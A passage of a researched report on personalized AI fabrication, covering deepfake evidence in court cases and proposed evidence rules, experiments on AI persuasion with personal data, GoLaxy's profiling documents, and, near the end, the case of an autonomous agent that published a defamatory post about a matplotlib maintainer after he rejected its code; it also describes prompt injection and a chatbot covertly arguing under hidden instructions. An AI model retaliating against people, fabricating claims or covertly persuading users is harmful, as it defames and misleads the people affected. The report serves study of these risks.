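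The trial judge admitted the video, a jury convicted the defendant of third-degree sexual abuse, and two appeal courts upheld the conviction. The Iowa Supreme Court held that the woman's detailed recognition was enough to authenticate the video. The defense lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but presented no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and the court ruled that speculation did not raise a genuine question about its authenticity.

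Everything the woman recognized was visible, so someone with photographs of her, her room and the defendant's hand would have had much of what a forger needed. Her recognition can't rule out such a person, but it does narrow the possible forgers to people with access to those pictures, and the defense offered no evidence that any of them had made the video. The ruling is harsher on an innocent defendant when the device is missing, because his experts have no original file to examine. But if courts excluded every video whose source device police couldn't find, an abuser could keep a genuine recording out of court by destroying his phone.

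New York's highest court gave recognition less weight in *Matter of M.S.*, decided in February 2026. A family court had relied largely on recordings from a hacked security camera when it found that a mother had failed to protect her daughter from abuse. An intermediate court held that any doubts about the recordings affected only their weight as evidence. The highest court ruled 4–3 that the recordings were inadmissible, according to Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments to Challenge Admission*.

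The majority was troubled by the bizarre way the clips surfaced and by the long gap between their creation and their recovery. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence* reports that the majority also found matching a video's details to a witness's observations more suspect now that deepfakes are common. Showing the right location was not enough. The facts differ enough that both decisions could be right, but the New York majority considered how easily a fake could contain the right details, while the Iowa court wanted evidence that the particular video before it was fake. If the New York clips were genuine, the stricter approach excluded real evidence that a child was in danger.

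### How a California judge caught a fake

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was a housing dispute in which the plaintiffs represented themselves. In March 2025 they asked for judgment without a trial and attached videos and other exhibits. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that generative AI had created or altered nine of them, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). In two videos the supposed witness spoke in a monotone and did not pause where a person normally would. Her mouth movements also did not match her words, as Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reported.

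When Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain, they replied in part that an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had captured the evidence. EDRM, an organization concerned with electronic evidence, quotes the judge's response that Apple's AI features arrived only with iOS 18 and needed a much newer phone. The old phone's own software therefore couldn't explain signs of AI in the files. She dismissed the case permanently in September 2025 and refused to reconsider in November (TechSpot, *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*).

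The case is weak evidence that judges can catch good fakes. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin call the video primitive by current standards and made a more realistic version with a popular consumer model. The original looked very little like the real witness. Photographs and recordings of her could have helped a forger improve the likeness, and a newer model would probably have fixed the stiff face.

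Kolakowski also had doubts about some voicemails and other video testimony but did not resolve them. Federal magistrate judge Matthewman quotes her in *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* as saying the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to do so. She could spot an obvious fake by watching it, but checking a more convincing one would have required evidence from outside the file.

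### What forensic examination can establish

Because a screenshot is only a picture of a message, examiners look for the records that a real message leaves in several places. In a device extraction, an examiner copies data from the phone's storage, which may include the message database, message times and some deleted files. The recipient's phone and the company that carried the message may hold matching records. A forger who has read years of someone's texts can imitate the wording, but doing so doesn't create an entry in the phone company's logs.

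| Record | What it can help establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Device extraction | Whether a message or photo is in the phone's own storage | Who was using the phone |
| Server or phone company log | Whether an account or number sent something at a given time | Who was using the account, and often what the message said |
| Timestamps and other metadata | Whether a file's date and claimed device fit the story | Whether someone changed the clock or the metadata |
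| Hash value, a short code computed from a file's contents | Whether a copy is identical to an earlier file | Whether the earlier file was genuine |

These records are most useful when different people control them. Someone can change the clock on their own phone, but not the time in a phone company's log. Melissa Sims says phone company records showed she hadn't sent the text that police arrested her over. A missing record is weaker evidence than a contradictory one, because companies delete old logs and some messaging services keep little information about each message.

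Server logs also can't show that a message is false if someone sent it from the real account. The killers who texted their victims' families from the victims' own phones created genuine phone company records. An intruder who sends an email from someone's mailbox likewise creates genuine server logs. Investigators then have to find out who was using the phone or account, for example from login addresses or the phone's location.

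Comparing a recording with the data on the server can also reveal deletions, which can mislead a jury even when no AI is involved. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Belt*, prosecutors used home security footage with missing segments ranging from a few seconds to more than 22 minutes. The footage did not show a car running over the victim or who was driving at the time. Police had obtained it from someone related to a potential suspect and had not checked it against the server data. No witness explained the gaps. In July 2026 the court declined to rehear the case. A dissenting opinion argued that the footage needed a better foundation and that advances in AI video made stricter standards necessary.

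### Detection software

Detection software looks for patterns that AI systems leave in images, sound or text. Heaton and colleagues call it brittle because it can be very accurate on clean test files but fail on real-world fakes, even after a change as simple as applying a filter, and because developers often have to recalibrate it when new generators appear. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (International Business Times UK, October 2026) reported similar concerns from OpenAI. Neither source gives error rates for disputed exhibits, and rates from clean test files would be a poor substitute.

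Even if a detector's error rates were known, the meaning of its result would also depend on how common fakes are among the files tested. The table compares two hypothetical detectors. The better one flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine files, while the worse one flags 60% of fakes and 20% of genuine files.

| Detector | Share of tested files that are fake | Chance that a flagged file is fake | Chance that an unflagged file is fake |
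|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Better | 50% | 95% | 10% |
| Worse | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| Worse | 50% | 75% | 33% |

If a court ran the better detector on every exhibit and few were fake, most of the exhibits it flagged would be genuine. A flag would be much more reliable if the court tested only exhibits that someone had good reason to doubt. But compression and filters could make the better detector perform about as badly as the worse one, and the court might not know.

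Even a perfect detector of AI-generated content would miss some personalized fabrications, such as a real photograph presented with a false date or a screenshot altered by hand.

Courts may also refuse to rely on a detector's score. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a state court excluded video that a defense expert had openly enhanced with AI, partly because forensic video analysts had not peer-reviewed the tools and could not reproduce the results. A lawyer could raise the same objections to a detector.

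Proving that something is fake is hardest in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. In September 2026, a New Hampshire jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in the state's first deepfake prosecution. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) connects the verdict to the growing difficulty of proving that AI generated something. That may be right, but an acquittal doesn't show which part of the case the jurors doubted or that the content was genuine. A flag with a 75% chance of being correct would not be enough for a conviction by itself.

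### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by using public awareness of deepfakes to cast doubt on a real recording or message. Heaton and colleagues report that defense lawyers have begun to use this "deepfake defense." Personalized fabrication could strengthen the defense. A man who sent threats full of private details could once have struggled to explain how anyone else knew them. Now he can suggest that his former partner gave their old messages to an AI assistant and asked it to write more in the same style.

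Judges already have some ways to limit unsupported claims that evidence is fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court agreed that the trial judge could exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defense had not connected it to the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court overturned a judgment for the defense after its lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured."

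Judges allow lawyers to argue that a recording could be a deepfake when there is a real gap in the evidence. Matthewman describes *United States v. Whitehead* (2024), in which an agent couldn't confirm whether anyone had altered recorded phone calls before the FBI received them. The defense questioned him about deepfakes in front of the jury, which convicted anyway. The trial judge later ruled that the jury could reasonably accept the recordings.

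Requiring forensic proof for every disputed item would make lying harder but would also exclude genuine evidence. A woman whose partner threatened her may have only screenshots, because he broke her phone or deleted the messages from a shared account. Heaton and colleagues warn that routine forensic investigations could severely slow the courts and disadvantage people who can't afford experts.

If 95 of every 100 screenshots offered in court were genuine, and 30% of the people with genuine ones could no longer produce the phone, a rule requiring device data would exclude about 28 genuine screenshots to stop at most five fakes. Nobody knows the real proportions, and the balance would be different if fakes were common. The rule would also protect someone falsely accused with a screenshot, so neither admitting all screenshots nor always requiring the phone is satisfactory.

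### Proposed federal rules

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, is keeping a working draft of Rule 901(c) in reserve as a compromise. Under the draft, a party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication." The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. One passage in the committee's report assigns this second burden to the challenger, but the draft's text clearly places it on the party offering the item.

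A challenge under this draft would have failed at once in *Amyda*, because the defense had no evidence of manipulation. If the defense had produced some, the woman's recognition might no longer have been enough. According to the committee's note, a witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is genuine, so testimony from someone with knowledge would not ordinarily meet the higher standard.

That could be a serious problem for an abuse victim who has only screenshots. The note says a broad claim that evidence is a deepfake is not enough to start an inquiry, but it doesn't say whether an accused man's sworn denial would be. If a judge accepted his denial as enough, the victim's own testimony might not get her screenshots admitted. The draft also covers only generative AI, so a hand-edited screenshot would remain under the old standard, even though the person disputing it may not know how it was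 made.

The committee decided in May 2026 that no change to Rule 901 was warranted for now, because courts had dealt with few possible deepfakes. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported having dealt with the issue, or 1.6% of the 931 judges that International Business Times UK says were surveyed. Waiting avoids new burdens on honest parties and lets the committee see what courts need, but the survey results leave out any fakes that no one questioned.

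In a federal case in Texas, a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a grand jury indicted someone for something that never happened. Prosecutors later dropped the case. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, Brinsa (2026) found no sign in the public record that a forensic examination had exposed the material, and no proof that generative AI had made it. The committee learned of the case only because one judge mentioned it in a survey response.

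Critics want faster or stronger action. Matthewman would raise the standard once a challenger had shown something like reasonable suspicion or probable cause, and would require parties to give early notice of any AI-generated evidence they plan to use. A deliberate forger would ignore the notice requirement, but doing so would give the judge another reason to exclude the evidence. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* describes an earlier proposal by the law professor Rebecca Delfino to have judges decide authenticity instead of juries. Delfino cited early studies suggesting that jurors can't detect deepfakes. The committee rejected the idea, and judges might not do much better without forensic help.

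A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that a party openly presents as AI output, such as a facial recognition match. If no expert testified about the output, it would have to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The rule could apply to a deepfake detector's score, but it would not directly guard against deepfakes.

The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association supported acting now because parties already use AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the published text would encourage unreliable evidence. Matthewman agreed that the text would invite parties to avoid cross-examination, since a lawyer can't question a program. The committee's revised draft partly addresses this concern by ordinarily requiring an expert unless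 there is other strong proof of reliability.

The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the original Rule 707 in May 2025, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee chose in May 2026 to study both drafts further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule was necessary. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

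State courts have their own rules and are responding separately. The Iowa and New York decisions interpret existing standards, while a California task force is preparing guidance on AI-generated evidence. The National Center for State Courts has published short guides with questions for judges to ask about suspect material.

Even a strict version of Rule 901(c) would do little before trial. Apart from the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence don't apply to grand juries, arrest warrants or bail decisions, so the draft rule would not have prevented the Texas indictment. At that stage, an innocent person's protection depends largely on whether police and prosecutors ask for the original file and compare it with records the accuser doesn't control.

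## Disinformation tailored to its reader

Tailored disinformation faces fewer checks than a false alibi. Police who doubt a screenshot can ask for the phone it came from. Someone who reads a false story about a candidate can't demand the original evidence, and has little reason to investigate because being wrong will probably have no immediate consequences for them. But persuading readers is difficult, because they often already have an opinion about the subject or don't care enough to form one.

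A message can be false, persuasive or fitted to one reader, in any combination. Suppose a campaign to stop a town from building a flood barrier falsely claims that the barrier would double insurance premiums. It can make the claim more persuasive with invented figures and a quotation from an engineer, without knowing who will read it. For one resident, it can also mention that her basement flooded in 2023 and that her insurer wrote to her in March. Measuring the data uplift means comparing that last version with the best one written without her details. An experiment that compares a tailored message with a neutral text or a human-written message also measures the model's general skill at persuasion.

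Models are good at persuading people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Models can also argue for falsehoods. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models persuaded people 83% of the time and human persuaders did so 65% of the time. Models and humans taken together were more persuasive when their claim was true, but for models alone the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

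### What the 81% figure compares

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much-cited result in favor of personalization. In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each spent about ten minutes arguing an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

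The table shows the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate, relative to debates between two people without any personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

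The 81.2% figure therefore compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it includes the effect of replacing the human with a model. It is an increase in odds, not probability. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with data was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812).

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of personalization. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data (1.812 ÷ 1.219 is about 1.49), and the original article reported this difference as significant, with a P value of 0.04. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) attributes this value to a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. With only 150 debates for each type of opponent, the experiment was too small to determine whether the data had no effect or more than doubled the odds.

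In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) treated the larger figure as the effect of personalization when deciding how many participants they needed. Their 835 participants read texts on ten divisive issues, and every text written by a model was tailored to its reader's profile. GPT-4's tailored texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. Training a small open model on persuasive arguments made it more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. The experiment included no untailored persuasive texts, so it can't show whether tailoring helped or hurt, but it does show that a tailored text can fail to persuade.

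Other studies have found evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran 33 tests of messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles. The effect was in the expected direction in 30 tests and statistically significant in 20. These tests covered attitudes and intentions toward products and political appeals, and a reader can like an advertisement more without believing any new fact. The cancer charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues had mixed results.

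*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans (an effect size of 0.02). But only one of its 12 comparisons involved personalization, and it came from Salvi and colleagues' debates. The meta-analysis therefore provides almost no evidence to settle the disagreement over whether personal data makes models more persuasive.

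### Personal data compared with other methods

The largest experiment found that personalization made AI slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations labeled with participants' opinions, reasons and nine other traits, and trained a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

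Personal data added an average of 0.43 points to the change in opinion across all three methods, and no method in any study added more than one point. The average condition in the experiments shifted opinion by 9.4 points, so personalization added roughly a twentieth of that. The table compares personalization with other changes the researchers tested.

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
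| Using personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one written message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

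Hackenburg and colleagues report that training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. The 27% gain came from telling models to use facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. The 51% gain is a best case, since for commercial models, which had already been through extensive training, choosing among replies helped only slightly more than personal data did.

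The models often made inaccurate claims when they were set up to be most persuasive. Across all conversations, 81% of their checkable claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Almost 30% of claims were inaccurate under the combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive.

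Inaccuracy did not seem to cause the persuasion. The number of claims predicted changes of opinion, and once the researchers accounted for that, the number of false claims made no clear difference. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the results fit a simple explanation, that people respond to a large amount of relevant-sounding information without checking it. A campaign can supply such information without knowing anything about its readers.

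### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A model could also respond to signals that readers don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against one of their opinions. In two of these conversations, the model received the measurements along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without saying so. The researchers told participants about the sensing after the second conversation.

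Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the model's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, participants' opinions moved an average of 0.57 points further toward the model's position, on a seven-point scale, when it had the signals than when it didn't. Their opinions moved at least one point toward its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

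The effect is large for such a small study, but it may have little to do with the signals. In conversations without sensing, the researchers removed both the measurements and the instructions to adapt. A model that received the same instructions and someone else's heart rate might have done equally well. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, and a more assertive style alone could have made it more persuasive. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the model recognized anyone's emotions. Testing the model with false signals would show whether it matters that the signals come from the person it is talking to.

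### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments guaranteed that participants would see the persuasive message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

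| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Estimated shift in a vote on a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for the vote shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The measured shift was one point, but the true shift could easily be zero. The effect on the broader measure of opinion, which combined three questions, was barely statistically significant.

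Covert persuasion failed partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that steered users toward economic topics. Even among people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot also said less about basic income in covert conversations, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open one.

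Even this restrained approach made participants slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and would be easier to catch.

The result is reassuring about a company covertly instructing its assistant to shift political opinions, but less so about a stranger sending someone a false message. The stranger can choose when to send it, without waiting for the reader to bring up the economy. The covert instruction also called for brief arguments about a policy, without telling the model to lie or to use what it knew about the participant.

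### Tests with memory

Six demographic facts give a model much less information about a person than their email would. No published experiment appears to have given a model real, long-term chat histories for some readers but not others, and then measured whether the readers believed a falsehood. A few come close in some respects.

Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to bring a "handoff document" from their usual assistant. The document could include their preferences, instructions and conversation history, and their new chatbot received it with every conversation. Because participants in all groups could bring one, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the history.

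*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), randomly varied a model's memory of its users. Over five days, 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a long survey, and a third's received no information about them. On the last day, participants had to list unusual uses for a household object and could accept the model's suggestions, some of which were impossible.

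People whose model had memory accepted no more impossible suggestions than people whose model had none. They accepted slightly more plausible ones, by 0.17 standard deviations, but the researchers did not correct this result for the number of tests they ran, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it matters more than the reassuring result about impossible suggestions, because a good fabrication is plausible. However, the suggestions were about household objects and did not draw on the participant's life, and five short conversations contain much less information than years of email.

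Memory may also help a persuader collect more personal information. In another exploratory result, the rate at which participants revealed such information grew faster over the days with the model that remembered them, although they did not report confiding in it more.

A long history with a user gives an assistant facts to use and may also make the user trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, models that had been helpful earlier were more persuasive in the final trial than models with a mixed record, while a good record made human persuaders little more persuasive. Someone who has had good advice from an assistant for two years might therefore believe a false statement from it even if the statement contains no personal details. Covert persuasion by Velez and colleagues' chatbot worked somewhat better on people who already trusted it, but the difference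 could be due to chance.

Developers can already build persuasive systems with long-term memory. *MERIT* (2026) describes one that stores a person's history and lessons from past attempts at persuasion. It won 54 of 75 comparisons with a competing memory system on long-term consistency. These comparisons judged the quality of its dialogue with personas and did not measure whether a real person changed their mind.

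### Opinions on policy and claims about one's own life

Most of these experiments measured opinions, such as support for a basic income. When a false claim is about the reader's own life, personal details can make it more believable. Suppose a woman receives a message, apparently from her hospital, saying that it has suspended her surgeon and canceled Thursday's operation. No political loyalty would make her resist it, and the surgeon's name and the date give her a reason to think the message is genuine. In an argument about basic income, personal details may help a writer choose points she will like, but they aren't evidence that the policy would work.

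Policy experiments therefore probably understate how much more persuasive personal history could make a false claim of this kind. But the woman can also call the hospital, and will probably want to because her operation is at stake, whereas few people would call anyone to check a statistic about basic income.

In one part of the study *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants supplied a real decision they faced, which a model turned into a statement such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." This is more personal than a question about school uniforms, but it is still a matter of judgment. An experiment on tailored disinformation would need statements that are definitely false, which is ethically difficult when they concern someone's health or job. Researchers could use harmless falsehoods, such as a claim that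 the participant had once agreed to a meeting, and correct them immediately afterward.

Averages can also hide large effects on a few readers. If personal data moved one reader in 50 by 20 points and had no effect on the rest, the average gain would be 0.4 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found. This hardly matters for a campaign aimed at everyone, but it matters a lot for a fabricator who can tell from people's messages which of them are susceptible. The published averages can't show whether a susceptible group exists.

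The model without personal data may also have been too strong a baseline. In a conversation, participants tell the model what they think and why, so even a model with no profile can adapt to them after their first reply. A profile would probably add more to a single message, where the model has no replies to adapt to.

Other features of the experiments probably exaggerate the threat. Researchers paid participants for their attention, chose the subject and usually measured opinions within minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained. Outside an experiment, readers can also stop reading, and may hear the opposite view from a friend before they act.

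Models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o would probably make better use of a user's long history, but they would also argue better without it, so it isn't clear that the advantage of having it would grow.

### Profiles of named people

Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, contain the most detailed public evidence that anyone wants to tailor propaganda to named individuals. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. According to Defense One (2025), GoLaxy appears to work in line with Beijing's national security priorities, but there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls it.

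Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed the documents in August 2025. In an essay reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they wrote that GoLaxy had assembled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. It also had profiles of over 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people, and maps of Taiwan's government institutions that recorded their political leanings and attitudes toward China. The Record describes the 117 members of Congress as Republicans and says GoLaxy's method was to collect social media posts, build psychological profiles and have generative AI write the content.

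GoLaxy's ambitions exceed its demonstrated results. According to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company privately claimed that it could reshape public opinion on behalf of the Chinese government and precisely target individual internet users. It called the technology the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. A company hoping to sell such a system to a government has reason to exaggerate. In *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Axios reported that it could not independently verify the documents, which were not yet public, and that GoLaxy denied the claims. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security has since released an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

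The evidence for the profiles is the strongest, but a profile of a senator could also be used for ordinary intelligence work. Evidence that the company used the system is weaker. Goldstein and Benson describe operations aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, while GoLaxy denies giving technical support for activities in either place. Goldstein and Benson also found signs that the company was preparing to expand to the United States, but its active operations seemed confined to the Indo-Pacific. None of these accounts identifies anyone who received and believed a message written from their profile, or measures any change in public opinion.

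Other recent operations used AI mainly to invent speakers, and the same material could go to any number of readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that relied on fake journalists and a think tank. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reported on accounts, probably from China, that had generated comments and images blaming AI data centers for families' electricity bills. Graphika's *The #Americans*, published days before the midterm elections, found three groups of accounts posing as American voters and linked them to the long-running Chinese operation Spamouflage.

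Cost alone may not explain that choice, since an agent can already profile someone cheaply. Operators may simply gain little by tailoring messages on political subjects, as one would expect from the experiments. Or tailored messages may be harder to find, because each one goes to a single person and leaves no repeated text for investigators to match. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers it an open question whether even the campaigns that investigators find influence public opinion. A dossier makes more sense for a legislator than for an ordinary voter, because changing one legislator's mind could change a law. An experiment that averages over thousands of volunteers can't show how likely that is.

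## When the agent itself or an intruder starts the fabrication

Anyone using GoLaxy's system would have been trying to spread propaganda, but an agent can also produce a falsehood that its user never asked for. If a woman tells an agent that handles her email to get a refund from a hotel, the agent might falsely claim that a receptionist named in her booking promised one, because the hotel is more likely to pay if it believes this. A stranger could also email her instructions for the agent, which might follow them as though she had written them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The cause may also be the operator, the person who sets up and runs the agent. Some operators write careless instructions, such as never to back down in a dispute, and others want the agent to deceive people.

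Prevention depends on the cause, since blocking messages from strangers won't help if the operator's instructions are the problem. But in the best-known real case, even the victim isn't sure of the cause.

### A rejected contribution to matplotlib

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change that it said made one operation 36% faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for human contributors. He had set it aside for beginners and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make the change.

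The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services and can keep it working with little supervision. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, describes what the agent did next under the heading "Counterattack." The agent looked up Shambaugh's profile and past work on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share code, and found at least seven speed improvements by him that the project had accepted, including one of 25%. It then wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy, published it, and linked to it from the closed request. The agent's list of lessons from the episode includes "Research is weaponizable."

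Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is a series of four posts about the attack, the first of which the AI Incident Database has republished. The passages Shambaugh quotes from the attack mix facts with invented motives. He had closed the request, but the agent also described him as wondering, "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" and accused him of protecting "his little fiefdom." It searched the wider web for personal information and used what it found to argue that he was "better than this." Shambaugh says the agent also presented hallucinated details as truth. He doesn't list them, so it is hard to tell how much was false apart from the motives.

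The attack fits the definition of personalized fabrication fairly well. Anyone who looked up Shambaugh's record would have found real speed improvements, which made the charge of hypocrisy look sound, just as the real ward and doctor did for the false hospital excuse. The project had accepted his code and not the agent's because the task was for beginners, but the agent left this out.

All the personal details seem to have come from public sources. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated machine, and nothing suggests it could read Shambaugh's email. The case therefore shows no data uplift. Shambaugh was a difficult target because he had removed his information from data brokers and was careful about what he posted under his real name.

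The attack did not get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the speedup depended too much on the machine to be worth having. But the attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. His count was informal, and commenters may differ from people who only read. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

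### Who was responsible

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment," according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator used several companies' models in turn, so no single company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me."

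The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it, "you should act more professional." The operator still left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

The text file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down." It also included instructions not to be obnoxious or leak private information. Shambaugh found the file remarkably ordinary, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

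Shambaugh estimated the chances of three explanations.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's estimate | Some of the evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval | 75% | It worked day and night, and its long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent instructions at any time and waited six days to come forward |
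| A person wrote it while pretending to be an agent | 5% | No attack like this had happened before, and people often pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

The activity data are good evidence against the last explanation. Shambaugh found that the agent was active for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours into that period. But the data can't show whether the operator sent it a message during those eight hours.

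*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), another study from the same month, gives some reason to doubt the 75%. The six OpenClaw agents in the study rarely took the initiative and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told one to act autonomously. Rathbun's operator, however, had told it to schedule its own tasks and repeatedly told it not to ask. Even if Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right, the operator still chose to let an agent publish posts about real people without anyone reading them first.

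### The article that misquoted him

On February 13, the technology news site Ars Technica attributed several invented quotations to Shambaugh in an article about the attack. In one quotation, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content about a person can become "part of a persistent public record." The site withdrew the article two days later. Its editor-in-chief said an AI tool had generated the quotations, and the site later fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

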